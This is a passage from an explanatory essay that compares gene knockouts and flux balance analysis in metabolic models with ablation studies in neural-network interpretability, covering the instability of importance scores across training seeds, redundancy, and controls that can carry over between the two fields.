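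Biological evidence might carry over to DCell because each group of its neurons has a named counterpart in the cell. A biologist might therefore guess which groups matter from what the cell needs. But deleting a gene changes only DCell's input, while ablating a group of neurons changes DCell itself. The guess would also fail if a group's importance depended on the random weights that training started from.

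Researchers can check for this by training the same network again from different random weights. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, reviewed 25 networks of this kind, including DCell, and found that only one team had trained its network repeatedly. They then retrained two others. Across 50 new runs of P-NET, which predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread, accuracy hardly changed and many importance scores stayed similar, but some changed a lot. In two layers, the part that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the new ones. For DTox, which predicts whether compounds are toxic, the correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one run's ranking could be nearly the reverse of another's.

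Redundancy can produce this instability. Suppose two subsystems always have equal activity, a = b, and the output is w₁a + w₂b. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions. One run might settle on 0.9 and 0.1, and another on 0.1 and 0.9, which reverses the importance of the two subsystems. FBA has the same ambiguity when two food routes are equally efficient and the solver picks one.

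*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers, also connects redundancy with unreliable explanations. It describes ParsVNN, a pruned network related to DCell that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. Pruning removed up to 90% of the genes, and predictions improved on all five datasets. Many of the named parts in the unpruned network were therefore unnecessary for its task, even if a cell needs them.

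A score can also be stable for reasons unrelated to what the network learned from the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the labels in P-NET's training data, so that there was nothing real to learn, and trained the network 51 times. The importance scores still agreed between runs, and their correlation with the scores from the real data was 0.48. Much of a part's score therefore seems to come from its position in the wiring. After the researchers subtracted the shuffled-label scores, the gene AR still scored high, which fits its known role in prostate cancer. The score of TP53, a gene with many functions, became negative.

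These networks may not need their biological wiring to predict well. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, replaced the wiring of 15 networks with random connections of the same density. All 15 predicted at least as well as before, and three predicted better. For two networks, the researchers also compared importance rankings between the biological and random versions, and found correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. However, Selby and colleagues cite a study in which random wiring made P-NET less accurate, so the biological wiring may help in some cases. Neither result comes from DCell. There is currently little basis for treating a subsystem's importance in DCell as a fact about the cell, or for using facts about the cell to predict that importance.

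### Where the comparison holds

In both fields, removing one part at a time misses backups. Whether a part is essential also depends on the test conditions, such as the growth medium for a gene or the prompts for a neural component.

Backups may work differently in metabolic models and neural networks. *Lethality and synthetic lethality in the genome-wide metabolic network of Escherichia coli* reports 55 synthetic lethal pairs of reactions in a model. In 64% of them, one reaction carries no flux until the other is blocked, then takes over almost all of the flux. These backups are fully dormant, whereas most of the neural components that Ahmad and colleagues tested responded gradually. FBA may explain some of the dormancy, because it sends all the food through the better of two routes even if a living cell would use both.

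In both fields, a part's activity is a poor guide to whether it is needed. Krishnamurthy, Harish and Subramanian (2026), in *NAViFluX*, calculated the fluxes in an intact *E. coli* model and sorted the reactions by whether laboratory screens had found their genes essential. The essential reactions carried less flux than the dispensable ones (P = 4.36 × 10⁻¹¹). Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that large fluxes tend to run through parts of metabolism with several routes, while essential reactions are bottlenecks without alternatives.

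The biomass reaction gives another reason to expect that a part's activity may not show how much it is needed. If a cell needs 10 units of an amino acid and 0.01 units of a vitamin for each unit of growth, the vitamin pathway carries a thousandth as much flux, but blocking either pathway stops growth. Activity was also a poor guide in DistilGPT2, where pruning the neurons that responded most to place names did less damage than pruning random ones. The two cases have different causes, but both are reasons to remove a part before calling it important.

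### Where the comparison breaks down

A molecule used in one reaction is no longer available to another, a constraint that the equation Sv = 0 represents, whereas any number of attention heads in a transformer can read the same vector. Blocking the step from A to B in the toy cell forces the flux into biomass to zero, but a transformer with an ablated head still passes a full vector to its later layers, which may use it to assign high probability to a wrong answer. The value that replaces the head's output therefore matters a great deal in ablation, and metabolic models are little help in choosing it.

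Another difference is that a cell's genes exist whether or not anyone studies them, while interpretability researchers usually start by dividing the network into components, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a logit, and the cut-off for calling a part essential is a drop of 0.6. If the neuron is replaced with two copies, each with half the output weight, the network computes the same function. But ablating either copy lowers the logit by only 0.5, so one essential part has become two dispensable ones. With sparse autoencoders, the researcher also chooses a random seed, which can substantially affect the quality of the concepts the autoencoders learn, according to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026).

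FBA also searches for the best flux pattern and will use any bypass in the model. *A Topology-Based Machine Learning Model Decisively Outperforms Flux Balance Analysis* (2025) gives this as a reason why FBA underrates the importance of genes. A forward pass involves no such search. Self-repair can hide a loss after an ablation, but the later components still apply their fixed weights to whatever they receive, even if other activations would give a better answer.

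The redundancy has different origins too. Harrison and colleagues concluded that yeast genes back each other up mostly as a by-product of partly separate functions that evolution has preserved. In a neural network, redundancy can remain after training simply because nothing removes it. *Deciphering gene regulation from gene expression dynamics using deep neural network* (2018) describes a network trained on changes in gene activity. The researchers blocked the influence of one gene on another to imitate a mutation in the DNA that connects them. They tested every link this way and found redundant connections, which penalising large weights during training hardly reduced. But when they removed some links at the start, the network could find a solution without them. The amount of redundancy in a trained network can therefore depend on a design decision, which gives no reason to expect the same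 amount as in yeast.

Finally, the accuracy of metabolic models reflects decades of correction. In a small example from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the model wrongly predicted growth without an enzyme that makes a building block for nucleotides, because another reaction bypassed it. Closing that route and adjusting the model's glucose uptake raised the AUROC for essential genes from 0.747 to 0.768. Attribution patching, the nearest neural equivalent, has no list of reactions to correct. Its errors come from approximating a nonlinear effect as linear, so we can't estimate their size from the accuracy of a well-curated *E. coli* model.

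### What researchers can borrow

Experimental designs and controls carry over because their logic doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. Removing parts together can expose backups among attention heads as well as among isoenzymes. Controls that carry over include removing random sets of the same size and confirming that a removal took effect. Researchers can also train the same network again from new random weights, a control that biologists lack because they can't rerun the evolution of *E. coli*.

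The two types of error carry over as well, though their usual causes differ:

| Error | Common cause in a metabolic model | Common cause in neural ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely essential | a nutrient, reaction or isoenzyme is missing from the model | the replacement value inserts false information |
| Falsely dispensable | the model uses a backup that the cell can't | other components mask part of the loss |

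Biologists fix the errors in the middle column by correcting the model, while interpretability researchers have to change the experiment, by trying another replacement value or ablating more components together.

Error rates don't carry over even from one organism to another. FBA finds most of the essential genes in *E. coli* but missed almost all of them in mouse, so we can't use either result to estimate the error rate for GPT-2.

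The share of parts that are essential doesn't carry over either. Towlson and Barabási note that about 83% of yeast genes are non-essential, compared with a predicted 93% of worm neurons, but they say it isn't clear whether the difference means anything. The share also varies between neural networks. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), networks that have learned general rules withstand the loss of neurons much better than networks that have memorised their training data. In the specially trained model of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 15 circuits reproduced the behaviour almost fully with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Those neurons are sufficient rather than individually essential, but the small number is probably due in large part to how the model was trained.

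A list of important components may not even carry over between two training runs of the same network. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared language-processing models that differed only in their random seed. On average, 40% to 60% of the units that mattered most in explanations of the models' decisions changed from one model to another. The study ranked units by measures such as attention, not by ablation. Ablation might give more stable lists, but a researcher would have to retrain the network and repeat the ablations to find out.
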